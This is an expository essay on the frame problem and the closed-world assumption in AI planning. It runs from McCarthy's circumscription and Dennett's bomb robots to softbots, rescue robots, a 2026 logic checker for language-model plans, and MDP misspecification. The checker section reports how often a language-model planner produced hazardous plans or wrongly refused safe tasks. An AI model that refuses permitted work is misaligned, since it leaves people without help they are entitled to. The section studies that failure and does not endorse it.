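2. The designer adds what is known about such obstacles, for instance that a leak is one and a lack of oars is another.
3. The logic compares all the worlds that fit these facts, and discards a world if another one has some of its obstacles, or none, and no new ones.
4. The program accepts whatever is true in every world that remains.

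The puzzle doesn't require an obstacle, so the remaining worlds have none and the crossing works. This conclusion depends on comparing worlds that may also differ in other facts, including whether the party gets across. The 1980 formula holds those other facts fixed, and later versions let the designer choose which ones may vary.

McCarthy anticipated the objection that if circumscription removes bridges because the puzzle mentions none, it should remove the oars as well. He answered by counting the *lack* of oars as something wrong with the boat, so that minimising the things wrong with the boat rules out a lack of oars. The model must then include "something wrong with the boat" as a kind of thing, alongside boats and people.

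In return, the program can withdraw a conclusion without anyone rewriting the rule. If someone adds the fact that the boat leaks, every world that fits the facts contains an obstacle, so it no longer follows that the boat can cross. The added fact doesn't have to name the fault. McCarthy's system can express "Besides leakiness, there is something else wrong with the boat" as an ordinary sentence, and he challenged other logicians to express it in theirs.

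Still, somebody has to supply that sentence, or a rule from which the program can derive it. If a hawk blocks the exhaust stack and no rule connects blocked stacks with engine trouble, the facts include no obstacle, so the program uses circumscription to conclude that the boat is fit to use. Similarly, a model could describe the parcel robot's trolley as "something that prevents entering the corridor", but a program whose rules treat a failed move as a slipped wheel would never derive that description.

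*The Need for Nonmonotonic Reasoning* describes these conclusions as conjectures that the stated facts include all the relevant ones. A program might act on them at once or, more cautiously, look for further facts first. McCarthy thought circumscription works as a rule of inference in puzzles and as a rule of conjecture in life, where a person on an actual riverbank would watch for a bridge. In 1977 he wrote that the question of when such a conjecture is plausible was "completely unstudied". Circumscription therefore closes the world explicitly and reversibly, but the world remains closed until someone states the exception.

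### The ramification problem

Actions also have indirect effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, by the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, describes a robot taking a teacup with a spoon in it out of a cupboard. If the action's description mentions only the cup, the persistence assumption implies that the spoon is still in the cupboard. The *ramification problem* is how to derive such indirect effects without listing them separately for every action.

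A general rule that a cup's contents are wherever the cup is leads to a contradiction when the robot takes a cup with a spoon in it out of the cupboard. The rule implies that the spoon has left the cupboard, but persistence implies that it is still there. One solution is to write the rule into the successor state axiom for location, so that a thing moves if the robot moves it or moves something that contains it. That axiom covers spoons, lids and teabags at once, and researchers have procedures that produce such axioms automatically for some kinds of general rule. The program still needs a record that the spoon is in the cup. The designer may also have thought of containers but overlooked a string that ties the cup's handle to the milk jug.

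### Dennett's three robots

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought these technical difficulties were symptoms of a larger one. His *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) illustrates it with a story about three robots, each of which learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb.

The first robot, R1, sees that the battery is on a wagon and pulls the wagon out. R1 knows that a bomb is on the wagon too, but it misses the ramification that the bomb will come along, and the bomb destroys it. Its successor, R1D1, deduces the consequences of an action before acting. The bomb explodes just after R1D1 has proved that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. The designers then teach the next robot, R2D1, to label consequences as relevant or irrelevant and to ignore the irrelevant ones. R2D1 sits outside the room, adding thousands of consequences to its list of things to ignore,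 until the bomb goes off.

Dennett argues that better information would not have saved R1D1. Even if it had the correct probability of every effect of every action, including 0.997 for the bomb staying on the wagon, it would still have to find that number among all the others in time. Rules about relevance don't help a program that works by deduction, either. Dennett quotes the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who observed that extra axioms can only add theorems. The program would still derive every unwanted conclusion, along with statements that those conclusions are irrelevant.

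Dennett used the name "frame problem" for the general problem of planning in real time with a large stock of knowledge, which Hayes called "the whole pudding". Dennett knew that McCarthy and Hayes had meant something narrower. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, defines the wider problem as explaining how "non-magical systems" are sensitive to what is relevant in a given context.

### Fodor's argument that relevance has no local test

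Jerry Fodor, also a philosopher, argued that no program could determine whether a fact is relevant by inspecting only that fact and its immediate surroundings. In science, evidence from any field may bear on a theory. Fodor held that the same is true of everyday beliefs about an action's consequences, so nobody can specify in advance which facts might matter. *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* (Gryz, 2013) gives an example that fits this claim. Dennett's robot had every reason to ignore temperature, but if the air outside the room were at −100 °C, it would freeze the bomb and make pulling out the wagon safe.

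Faster retrieval does not solve the problem of deciding which facts are relevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a search engine can find every page mentioning both "banana" and "mandolin" in a fraction of a second, but someone first has to think of searching for the two together. Writing out which facts matter in which contexts doesn't remove the difficulty, because the program must then recognise the context. Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, thought this led to an endless regress.

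Fodor's second argument targeted the persistence assumption itself. He defined a *fridgeon* as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on. When he turns the fridge off, every particle in the universe stops being a fridgeon, so a trivial action changes an enormous number of facts. Logic can still handle this, since one short axiom covers the whole effect. But the assumption that actions leave most things unchanged now depends on choosing sensible properties, and Fodor asked what principle guides that choice. Gryz reduces this to the relevance problem, which seems right. A particle's exact location changes even more often than whether it is a fridgeon, and planners leave location out because it is irrelevant to their tasks.

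### The logicians' reply

Patrick Hayes, who had named the frame problem with McCarthy, answered that "Fodor doesn't know the frame problem from a bunch of bananas". According to Lormand, Hayes and Drew McDermott protested that the philosophers' questions were unrelated to the original problem. McCarthy (1985) was milder in *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels*. He proposed keeping "frame problem" for the narrow problem and finding another name for the wide one. He also agreed with McDermott that non-monotonic reasoning had essentially solved the narrow problem.

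That was premature, because within about a year McDermott and Steve Hanks had published the Yale shooting problem, which defeated the simple rule of minimising change. Later solutions held up better. Shanahan judges the technical problem "more-or-less solved", even though a full solution also has to handle simultaneous actions, continuous change, uncertain outcomes and ramifications. Gryz doubts this because the thinking machines that the problem was supposedly holding up have not appeared. This argument is weak, because a thinking machine may need much more than a compact way to state what an action leaves unchanged.

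McDermott also had an answer to the question of computing time. Most working programs follow what he called the "sleeping dog" strategy, changing the entries that an action affects without checking the rest. STRIPS did this from the start. A program built this way does not need to prove anything about the colour of the walls, so R1D1's predicament results from its design. However, the strategy relies on the action's description to identify which entries the action affects.

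Other critics attacked Fodor's standard of rationality. Sperber and Wilson (1996), in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, describe someone who decides to cook osso bucco for Granny because she likes Italian food, forgetting her remark that good veal is no longer available. The decision is reasonable, although it ignores relevant evidence in the cook's memory. Sperber and Wilson conclude that nobody ever weighs everything relevant. In their account, people start with whatever comes to mind most easily and continue as long as this is productive, so they sometimes stop too soon. Steven Pinker's *So How Does the Mind Work* adds that Fodor measures common sense against what the scientific community has achieved over millennia.

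Fodor replied that a limit on thinking still has to fall in the right place, and that pointing to human fallibility does not explain how people place it. The objection is fair. Sperber and Wilson offer a principle for placing the limit, but it relies on a memory that evolution and learning have already organised so that useful things come up together. A program has to get that organisation from somewhere. But Fodor's larger conclusion, that relevance is a fundamental barrier to explaining thought as computation, does not follow. A program that checks only a few facts can still do well, even though any fact might matter. Experiments will have to settle whether language models now choose those few well enough.

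Dennett's own story shows what remains of the dispute. Suppose a planner has successor state axioms for the wagon, including one that says everything on the wagon moves with it. Its goal is for the battery to end up outside the room with the bomb still inside, and both start in the room. Working backwards from the goal, the planner finds that pulling out the wagon succeeds only if the battery is on it and the bomb is not. It looks up where the bomb is, finds it on the wagon, and rejects the plan. It never considers the walls or has to compile a list of irrelevant facts. The logicians are right on this point, since their methods handle all three robots' mistakes and the philosophers' arguments do not show otherwise.

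But the planner got this far because a designer had decided that wagons, batteries and bombs mattered, and had written an axiom for each way they could move. The philosophers were asking how anything decides for itself what matters, and neither circumscription nor successor state axioms were designed to answer that question. On the day when it is −100 °C outside, pulling out the wagon would save the battery, but the planner rejects the plan because none of its axioms connects cold with bombs.

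## How can a planner act when it knows only part of the facts?

The planner that rejected pulling out Dennett's wagon could look up where the bomb was because a designer had recorded it, but nobody can record the whole internet. In the early 1990s, researchers at the University of Washington built *softbots* (software robots), programs that planned actions on real Unix computers and networks. *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1994) describes one that took requests such as "Send the budget memos to Mitchell at CMU" and worked out which commands to run.

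The softbot might have a record of only one Mitchell at CMU (Carnegie Mellon University). Under the closed world assumption, it would conclude that there was no other, and the memos might go to the wrong person. If it treated everything missing from its records as unknown, it could never rule out another Mitchell, however many it found. The Unix command finger solved the problem by listing every Mitchell at CMU. After running it, the softbot recorded the names and the fact that the list was complete. Where no single command gave a full list, the softbot estimated how much work a search would take and asked the user for more detail if it would take a lot.

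### Knowing that a list is complete

Goals containing the word "all" cause the same trouble. *Omnipotence Without Omniscience* (Golden, Etzioni and Weld, 1994) gives the example of write-protecting all the files in a directory called /tex. A classical planner replaces this goal with a separate goal for each file on record. If it has recorded two files, it protects those two and stops, even if the directory contains ten. A planner that makes no closed world assumption can protect every file it finds and still be unable to prove it has finished, because there might be another file.

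Golden and colleagues built a planner for the softbot, called XII, that keeps two databases. One is its model of the world, which holds individual facts marked true or false. The other holds *local completeness statements*, each of which says that the model is complete on one topic. They write such a statement as LCW(Φ), for "local closed world", and define it as follows:

LCW(Φ): for every substitution θ, if Φθ is true in the world, then Φθ is in the model

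Here Φ is a description with variables, such as In(f, /tex), which means that f is a file in /tex. The substitution θ replaces the variables with particular names. Doherty, Lukaszewicz and Szalas (2000), in *Efficient Reasoning using the Local Closed-World Assumption*, express the idea as a condition on the agent's knowledge T. For every θ, T must imply either Φθ or its negation (T ⊨ Φθ or T ⊨ ¬Φθ), so the agent knows whether each fact of this form is true.

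To find out whether a particular fact holds, XII takes up to three steps:

1. If the model contains the fact, XII returns the value recorded there.
2. If not, but a local completeness statement covers the fact, XII returns "false".
3. Otherwise, XII returns "unknown".

Suppose the softbot has never looked inside /tex, so it doesn't know whether notes.tex is there. It runs ls -a, a command that lists every file in a directory, and finds paper.tex and proofs.tex. It adds these two facts to the model and LCW(In(f, /tex)) to the other database. It can now conclude that notes.tex is not in /tex. The LCW statement replaces an infinite number of negative facts, because there are infinitely many possible file names. Golden and colleagues stress that the softbot has not assumed anything, because the command does return the full list.

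XII can now break up an "all files" goal as a classical planner would. For example, to print everything in a directory, it plans and runs `ls -a`, then makes and carries out a plan to print each file it found.

### How the softbot gains and loses complete knowledge

A local completeness statement can stop being true, so XII updates its statements after every action. Suppose the softbot knows every file in /tex and the length of each one, which is the statement LCW(In(f, /tex) ∧ Length(f, l)). Its own actions affect this statement in different ways:

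| The softbot's action | Effect on the statement |
| --- | --- |
| Compresses a file in /tex | Removes it, because the length of that file is now unknown |
| Moves in a file of unknown length | Removes it until the softbot measures the new file |
| Moves a file out of /tex | None, because the softbot still knows the lengths of the rest |
| Deletes every file in /tex | Creates it, even if the softbot knew nothing about /tex before |

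XII also accounts for these effects while planning. If a later step needs all the lengths and another step would compress a file, XII can reorder the steps or make sure that the file is not in /tex when the lengths are needed. If a step would bring in a new file, XII can add a step to measure it.

Other people's actions are harder to deal with, because XII's method assumes that nobody changes anything without the softbot detecting it. Suppose a colleague saves notes.tex in /tex a minute after the softbot lists the directory. The completeness statement is now false, but it stays in the database, and XII still returns "false" when queried about whether notes.tex is there. This is the same error that the closed world assumption produces, but confined to one directory. According to Golden and colleagues, the working softbot relaxed XII's assumption by giving its beliefs expiry times and recovering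 from errors caused by wrong information. An expiry time is a guess about how often other people change things, so it makes such errors rarer but doesn't rule them out.

### What the statements saved

A planner can also use local completeness statements to decide when to stop looking. If a softbot is looking for an Alaska Airlines flight for under $80 and the airline offers none, asking travel agents is pointless. But a softbot with no record that the airline's list is complete will ask them anyway, and may contact the same agent several times through different telephone directories. The XII planner skips any search for a fact that a completeness statement covers.

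Golden and colleagues measured the benefit of the statements by running the softbot with and without them on two sets of tasks, mostly finding and moving files. In the first set, 9 of the 22 tasks were impossible. The softbot executed 55 steps in 109 seconds of computing time with the statements, and 724 steps in 966 seconds without them. In the second set, all 14 tasks were possible, and the softbot took 94 seconds with the statements and 160 seconds without them. In a typical file search without the statements, it listed directories unnecessarily 16 times.

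The ninefold gain in the larger set depends heavily on the limit of 100 seconds per task. Without the statements, the softbot ran out of time on eight of the 22 tasks, and those eight account for roughly 800 of the 966 seconds. A longer limit would probably have widened the gap. Much of the benefit seems to come from giving up early, since a softbot with complete knowledge of where a file could be can quickly establish that the file does not exist.

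### Exceptions

XII's method draws no false conclusions from true records, but it misses some conclusions that follow from them. Doherty and colleagues make this point about the later journal version, *Sound and Efficient Closed-World Reasoning for Planning* (Etzioni, 1997). A particular weakness is that a completeness statement cannot have exceptions. Babaian and Schmolze (2000), in *PSIPLAN*, give an example in which /tex contains a.ps, a PostScript file, and fig, whose format is unknown. Because fig might be a PostScript file, the softbot must drop the statement that it knows all the PostScript files in /tex. It then also loses the knowledge that no file other than these two is a PostScript file in /tex.

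Babaian and Schmolze replace the statement with a general denial that lists its exceptions:

∀x ( x ≠ a.ps ∧ x ≠ fig → ¬( PostScript(x) ∧ In(x, /tex) ) )

The formula means that /tex contains no PostScript files except a.ps and possibly fig. Reasoning with such formulas takes time polynomial in their size. Babaian and Schmolze's later paper, *Efficient Open World Reasoning for Planning* (2006), presents a scheme that remains complete when the set of all objects is unknown or infinite, so it does not depend on domain closure.

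Doherty and colleagues get a similar result from circumscription, McCarthy's method of minimising exceptions. In their example, a drone with a camera should be able to assume that it has seen every moving vehicle in a region except the gray ones. Given four cars, the program concludes that the drone has seen one of them, a blue car moving in the region. Whether it has seen the other three is unknown, because one is gray, one may be parked and one is not known to be in the region.

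A camera is a weaker basis for such a statement than a directory listing. The operating system keeps the list of files, so ls -a cannot miss one. Doherty and colleagues let the drone assume that its image software has identified every car in view, and such software does miss cars. The logic is equally valid in both cases, but the completeness of the drone's information is again only an assumption.

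### Goals about people nobody has found yet

Unlike a softbot, which can list a directory before it plans, a rescue robot cannot list the injured people in a building before it searches. *Integrating a Closed World Planner with an Open World Robot* (Talamadupula, Benton and colleagues, 2010) addresses this problem for a robot that had to reach the end of a corridor by a deadline. On the way, the robot learned that there might be victims in the rooms along the corridor and that it should report where they were. The planner had no names for these people or for the rooms, so it could not represent the goal in the usual way.

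They introduced the *open world quantified goal*, which describes objects that the robot may find and what to do about them. For the rescue task, it has five parts:

- a type of object to search through (zones, such as rooms);
- a type of object to look for (humans);
- a condition that marks the search of a zone as finished (the robot has looked for a human there);
- facts to assume about whatever turns up (the human is injured and is in that zone);
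- a goal for each one (report the victim, for a reward of 100).

The reporting goal is *soft*, so the planner may skip it if the cost exceeds the reward. Reaching the end of the corridor is a *hard* goal, which every plan must achieve.

When the robot's sensors detect a doorway, the system adds a room to the model and connects it to the corridor. It then adds a placeholder victim in that room and a goal of reporting the victim. An ordinary closed world planner can treat the placeholder like any other object, and it sends the robot in to look if the reward justifies the trip. Once the robot has looked, the system deletes the placeholder and plans again with whatever the robot found. The alternative is to prepare a branch of the plan for every possible door and room, which Talamadupula and colleagues considered infeasible when there could be many.

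They tested this on a real wheeled robot with three rooms. One room contained a green box that stood for a victim, one contained a blue box that stood for a healthy person, and one was empty. In 16 runs they varied the deadline, whether actions had a cost, whether reporting had a reward, and whether the reporting goal was soft or hard. The robot entered the first room and reported the green box in 12 runs. In the other four, the reporting goal was soft and had no reward, so the planner ignored it. The robot never reported the blue box. With the short deadline and a hard reporting goal, the planner had no feasible plan after the first room, because the robot could not search the other rooms and still reach the end of the corridor in time.

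These runs show that the parts work together on a physical robot, and that soft goals matter when time is short. They did not compare the planner with another method, and three rooms barely tested its main simplification, which is to assume that every room holds a victim. If one room in fifty held a victim, the robot would still enter each one as if a reward of 100 were available there.

### Planning over sampled worlds

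Talamadupula and colleagues suggested *hindsight optimisation* as a way to balance the effort of looking against the likely reward, and Kiesel and colleagues used it for robots in open worlds in 2013. The planner randomly draws several complete worlds according to how likely each is. Every fact is specified in each world, so a closed world planner can find the best plan that begins with a given action. The planner averages the results for each possible first action across the worlds, takes the action with the highest average, and repeats the process after seeing what happens.

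Suppose a room has a one in five chance of holding a victim. The robot gets a reward of 100 for reporting a victim and a penalty of 30 for entering, and it cannot turn back once it has passed the door. The optimistic planner calculates a gain of 70 and sends the robot in. Hindsight optimisation samples possible worlds, and a typical sample of ten has a victim in two. Entering gains 70 in those two and loses 30 in the other eight, an average of −10, so the robot drives past.

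A known flaw of the method is that it plans in each sampled world as if the robot already had all the facts. Suppose the robot can also listen at the door, which reliably reveals whether anyone is inside but lowers the reward by 5, or wait, which lowers it by 1. Listening and then entering only if there is a victim is the best choice, with an average reward of 9. But each sampled world specifies who is in the room, so the planner calculates an average reward of 13 for waiting and then doing the right thing. It therefore chooses to wait, and because waiting reveals nothing, it makes the same choice again.

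Someone also has to design the generator that produces the possible worlds the planner samples. If the generator only places victims in rooms, the designer can set how often a room contains a victim, but no sampled world will contain a gas leak.

### Checking a language model's plan in open-world logic

Language models can now write the plans themselves, but some of these plans are unsafe. *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (Wu, Zheng et al., 2026) describes a program that checks them by reasoning in OWL 2, a standard logic language that uses the open world assumption. The program simulates the plan one step at a time and checks after each step whether anything now belongs to a class that the designers defined as unsafe, such as a running microwave that contains metal. If so, the language model receives an explanation and tries again. In one example, the model planned to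 heat soup in a metal pot. After the explanation, it changed the plan to pour the soup into a glass bowl.

Wu and colleagues rejected PDDL, the usual language for planning problems, because of its closed world assumption. They pointed out that if a robot's sensors miss an object, a PDDL checker treats the object as nonexistent. Similarly, if the model doesn't state that the stove works, the checker treats the stove as not working and rejects a good plan for cooking dinner. Their own system treats the stove's condition as unknown, so the robot can ask about it.

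One of these errors is too bold and the other too cautious, and which one occurs depends on how the designer worded the facts. A model that recorded "broken" instead of "working" would approve any stove that nobody had reported as broken. This strengthens the objection, since the wording of a fact should not decide whether a robot uses a faulty stove. However, the objection applies to PDDL's usual form and not to planning in general, because XII had returned "unknown" in such cases three decades earlier.

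The main test used 210 tasks in simulated kitchens, with Google's Gemini 2.5 as the planner:

| Set-up | Plans with a hazardous action | Tasks completed | Safe tasks wrongly refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language model alone | 11.9% | 56.8% | 16.5% |
| Language model with the safety rules in its prompt | 0.9% | 70.5% | 21.4% |
| Checker that rejects without explaining | 0.0% | 63.4% | 33.0% |
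| Full checker | 0.0% | 77.3% | 20.2% |
| Full checker, only rules drawn from documents | 11.0% | 57.8% | 15.5% |
| Full checker, only hand-written general rules | 1.0% | 70.4% | 23.7% |

The set-ups with a checker also had a hand-corrected description of each kitchen, which the language model on its own did not have. The gap between the top row and the full checker therefore reflects the description as well as the logic. The value of explanations is easier to judge, because the checker that only rejects plans had the same information as the full checker. Adding explanations raised completion from 63.4% to 77.3%.

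The choice of rules mattered even more. A language model drafted safety rules from about 40 documents, and experts approved 92 of the rules in two days. On their own, these rules left the planner about as dangerous as it was without a checker. In contrast, 13 general rules that people wrote by hand removed most of the hazards. One likely reason is that the simulator could not test many of the rules from the documents. For example, it has no raw meat, so no plan could contaminate vegetables with it.

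Wu and colleagues deliberately introduced faults into the kitchen descriptions in three scenarios. They described a plate as both plastic and metallic, marked the contents of a spray bottle as unknown, and removed the knife from a task that needed one. Each time, the system asked the user or declined the task. But all three problems were visible in the input, as a contradiction, the word "unknown" or a task that could not be done. If the camera misses a bottle of bleach, nothing in the description shows that it is missing. When Wu and colleagues tested their image software on 30 scenes, its object labels scored 76.3% against the simulator's list, and they acknowledge that overlooking a single chemical bottle could prevent the checker from detecting the danger.

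The open world assumption does not help with the missing bleach because the checker returns "safe" if it goes through every step without proving that something is unsafe. It treats an unproven danger as no danger, which applies the closed world rule to the conclusion instead of the facts. Wu and colleagues give the example of a cat in a microwave, which the system would not flag as unsafe without a rule that covers it. They propose broad rules, such as one against living organisms in microwaves, and more documents to draw rules from.

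### Facts that the planner has no words for

In all of these systems, the planner can treat a fact as unknown only if it can express that fact. The rescue robot creates a new room when it detects a doorway, so a hole in a collapsed wall adds nothing to its map, even if a victim is on the other side. The Internet Softbot could use a new online service only after someone had written a logical description of what the service needed and what it did.

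A planner's description of even a familiar command can be wrong. Golden and colleagues note that XII does not always need a list of files to achieve a goal about all of them. To let a user's group read every file in a directory, it can run `chmod g+r *`. The asterisk is meant to cover all the files, but in ordinary Unix shells it skips hidden files, whose names begin with a dot. If the softbot's description of the command doesn't account for hidden files, XII will record that the group can now read everything in the directory. It will then not check, because it doesn't search for facts it has already recorded.

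## Do Markov decision processes and reinforcement learning drop the assumption?

Classical planning assumes that every action has one certain result, that nobody else changes anything, and that the current state is known. A *Markov decision process* (MDP) replaces the first two assumptions with probabilities, and its partially observable version drops the third. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards, so nobody has to write down what the actions do. But a designer still decides in advance what the program can observe and do, and usually which states exist.

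### Probabilities over a fixed list

Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010), in *MDPs with Unawareness*, define an MDP by four parts:

- S, a finite set of states;
- A, a finite set of actions;
- P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- R(s, a, s′), the reward for that step.

For each state and action, the probabilities of all the next states in S add up to 1. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot reached that state.

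The parcel robot's gripper might slip one time in ten, and the caretaker might lock an unlocked office with probability 0.1 during any step. Both fit easily into P. The usual aim is a policy with the largest expected sum of rewards, where a discount γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. The best achievable value of a state satisfies

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ]

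where the sum runs over every s′ in S. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, note that every MDP has at least one optimal policy that assigns a single fixed action to each state, and that a standard technique, dynamic programming, can find it.

In a *partially observable* MDP, or POMDP, the robot receives an observation instead of the state. The model gains a set of observations and a function O(o | s′, a), the probability of observing o when action a has led to s′. The robot keeps a belief b, which gives a probability for each state. After action a and observation o, the new belief is

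b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) / N

N is the sum of the numerator over all states in S, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.3 that the office is locked. While it drives down the corridor, the caretaker locks the door with probability 0.1 if it is unlocked, which raises the robot's probability to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37. The robot's camera, which is right nine times in ten, then gives the reading "locked". By Bayes' rule, the new probability that the office is locked is (0.9 × 0.37) / (0.9 × 0.37 + 0.1 × 0.63) = 0.333 / 0.396, or about 0.84.

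The 24 probabilities always add up to 1, so a corridor with a trolley in it gets no probability. A designer could add a 25th state called "something else", but would then have to specify how likely each observation is in that state and what the robot's actions do there. If the designer guesses these numbers, the robot may assign more probability to "something else" when something odd happens, but it will have no sound basis for choosing what to do.

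### How a robot becomes sure of a falsehood

Suppose the office has an automatic door that opens only some of the time. The designer has allowed for a bad door, which opens with probability 0.2 on each try, and a good one, which opens with probability 0.6. The actual figure is 0.45. The robot starts with equal belief in the two and tries the door 100 times, and it opens 45 times. Each opening multiplies the odds in favour of 0.6 by three, and each failure halves them:

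(0.6 / 0.2)⁴⁵ × (0.4 / 0.8)⁵⁵ ≈ 82,000

The robot is now more than 99.99% sure that the door opens 60% of the time, which is false. More evidence makes it even more certain. After 450 openings in 1,000 tries, its odds in favor of 60% are about 10⁴⁹ to 1.

The error can make the robot choose a slower route. If each try takes a minute and a detour takes two, the robot calculates that the door will take 1 / 0.6 ≈ 1.7 minutes on average, so it always chooses the door. The true average is 1 / 0.45 ≈ 2.2 minutes, so the detour would be quicker.

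This is misspecification, and *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) credits Berk (1966) with the first study of what happens to beliefs in such cases as data accumulate. Berk's result is that they concentrate on whichever hypothesis is closest to the truth. The measure of closeness is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which for a true distribution p and a hypothesis q is

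D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) ln( p(x) / q(x) )

In the door example, it is about 0.046 for the 0.6 hypothesis and 0.159 for the 0.2 hypothesis. The logarithm of the odds in favor of the 0.6 hypothesis grows by the difference, 0.113, with each try on average. Over 100 tries it grows by about 11.3, which multiplies the odds by about 82,000.

Adding hypotheses does not change the principle. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) extends the result to models with infinitely many dimensions, but *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) shows by example that the extended result needs further technical assumptions.

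Letting the robot consider every probability from 0 to 1 would correct its estimate, but the robot could still act badly. Suppose the door opens exactly when the caretaker is in, which is 45% of the time. The robot would settle on 0.45, the right average, but its model treats each try as a separate toss of the same coin. After one failure, the robot would therefore try again at once, when it should take the detour.

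Berk's result also assumes that the learner's actions don't affect what data it receives. But a robot that believes the door is a poor route takes the detour and stops collecting evidence about the door. According to *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019), Berk's result describes what such a learner ends up believing if its behaviour stabilises, but does not establish whether it will.

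### What learning without a model leaves fixed

Some reinforcement learning programs avoid the false belief about the door because they have no hypotheses about it. One common method, Q-learning, stores a number Q(s, a) for how well action a has turned out in state s. After each step with reward r, it adjusts that number:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum is over the next actions a′, and α sets how fast the scores change. The formula does not contain P. If taking longer reduces its reward, a robot that keeps trying both routes will find that the detour is quicker. It can also learn to stop driving into a trolley, even with no term for trolleys, because the score for entering the corridor falls with each failure. This is an advance on the planners that kept treating these failures as wheel slip.

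A program that learns "without a model" may still end up with one if it learns enough. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) builds on a proof about agents that can achieve a wide range of goals. An outsider can estimate the transition probabilities of such an agent's environment by giving the agent many goals and recording its choices. The original proof assumed a finite world that the agent observes in full. The 2026 work extends it to random policies, less general agents and, as its title indicates, partial observation.

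The designer of a Q-learning robot still fixes several things:

- *Observations.* If the sensors give the same reading with and without a trolley, the robot learns one score for both cases. The score is an average, too low on clear days and too high on blocked ones.
- *Actions.* The robot cannot learn to push the trolley aside if its controls don't allow pushing.
- *Reward.* If only delivery earns reward, broken glass in the parcel costs nothing.
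- *Resets.* In training, someone or something usually puts the robot back at the start after each attempt.
- *The line between agent and environment.* The designer decides which parts count as the robot.

*Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Bowling and Elelimy, 2025) points out that celebrated systems, including the Go program AlphaGo and a program that steers balloons in the stratosphere, trained in settings where the learner could always return to earlier states. These resets let researchers estimate a policy's expected reward by averaging over many episodes. Outside the laboratory, nobody can restore the world to an earlier state, so researchers can't take this average. The paper's example is that a reader can never return to the moment before reading one of its sentences.

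*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) cites a proof that an agent's optimal policy can change depending on where the boundary between agent and environment is drawn. If the parcel robot's "agent" is only the planning program, a slipping gripper is part of the environment, and the best response may be to try again. If the agent includes the gripper's motor control, it can also squeeze harder.

### Small worlds

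Statisticians met the problem of the fixed list before reinforcement learning existed. In 1954 Leonard Savage showed that anyone whose choices satisfy certain consistency rules acts as though they assign a probability to every state of the world and maximise expected utility. But he thought it would be "utterly ridiculous" to use the theory outside a *small world*. He summed up the approach with the proverb "Look before you leap", and its rival with "You can cross that bridge when you come to it", in a passage of *The Foundations of Statistics* reproduced in *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020).

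An MDP policy specifies the robot's action in every state before the robot gets there. This is easy with 24 states.

Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, explains why Savage limited his theory to small worlds. The theory's rules require only that a person's choices be consistent with one another, and a consistent person can still be badly wrong. Savage expected people to reach sensible probabilities by imagining each piece of news they might receive, asking what they would then believe, and revising their first impressions until everything was consistent. They can do this only if they can list all the news they might receive.

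Binmore argues that a person surprised by something they never considered should think again from scratch, and that their new probabilities may break Bayes' rule. If news rules out only possibilities other than E and F, Bayes' rule keeps the ratio of their probabilities the same. But someone who had never thought through the news beforehand might reasonably change their mind about which of the two is more likely.

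Binmore rejects the defence that experts should simply consider more possibilities, because a large world always exhausts anyone's capacity to do so. He points out that nobody blames Newton for failing to consider that a photon might be in two places at once. This seems right, but Binmore offers no formal account of how to think again, and says that none exists. Shafer's account in *Savage Revisited* (1986) is more useful to a designer. He says that people construct small worlds, and that an expected-utility analysis is an argument that a decision resembles a gambler's choice in a game of chance. The comparison is good for the parcel robot in an empty building at night, but it may be poor in a busy hospital, however carefully someone has estimated the probabilities.

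### Making room for the unforeseen

Economists have tried to extend Savage's theory to people who become aware of new possibilities. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2013) lets the set of states grow when a person discovers a new action or outcome. Suppose the robot has failed to enter the corridor and gives a probability of 0.6 to slipped wheels and 0.4 to a weak battery. It then becomes aware of trolleys and gives them a probability of 0.5. The paper's rule lowers the probabilities of the older explanations to 0.3 and 0.2, keeping their ratio at three to two. This is the opposite of ordinary Bayesian learning, which removes states and scales up the probabilities of the rest.

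The rule does not determine how much probability the trolley should get, and its treatment of the older explanations is open to dispute. A trolley suggests that someone is cleaning, so the floor may be wet, which makes slipped wheels more likely relative to a weak battery. Karni and Vierø could answer that this is ordinary evidence about floors, which the robot should take into account separately, after giving the trolley some probability. That is a fair reply, though in practice the robot gets the discovery and the evidence together. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) later allow a discovery to rule out some of the old states.

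A person may also expect to be surprised. Karni and Vierø (2016) model decision makers who assign a probability to discovering some unknown outcome, and a utility to outcomes they cannot imagine and that may not exist. With this approach, the robot could assign a value to its "something else" state and be more careful in strange buildings, but it still would not know what the something else was.

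Halpern and colleagues ask when a learner can discover what it is missing. They think unknown states cause no major problem, because a learner that reaches a new state can add it to its list. Some reinforcement learning algorithms do this, so they don't need a list of states at the start. But the learner has to recognize that the state is new. The parcel robot's sensors report "mail room" whether or not there is a trolley outside, so the robot doesn't add a new state to its list when there is one.

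Unknown actions are harder. Halpern and colleagues give the learner a special action, *explore*, which may reveal a new action. Let D(t) be the probability that the t-th attempt succeeds when all the earlier ones have failed and one action remains to be found. If each D(t) is below 1, whether the learner can reach near-optimal play in general depends on a sum:

- If D(1) + D(2) + D(3) + … grows without limit, it can.
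- If the sum stays finite, no algorithm can guarantee it.

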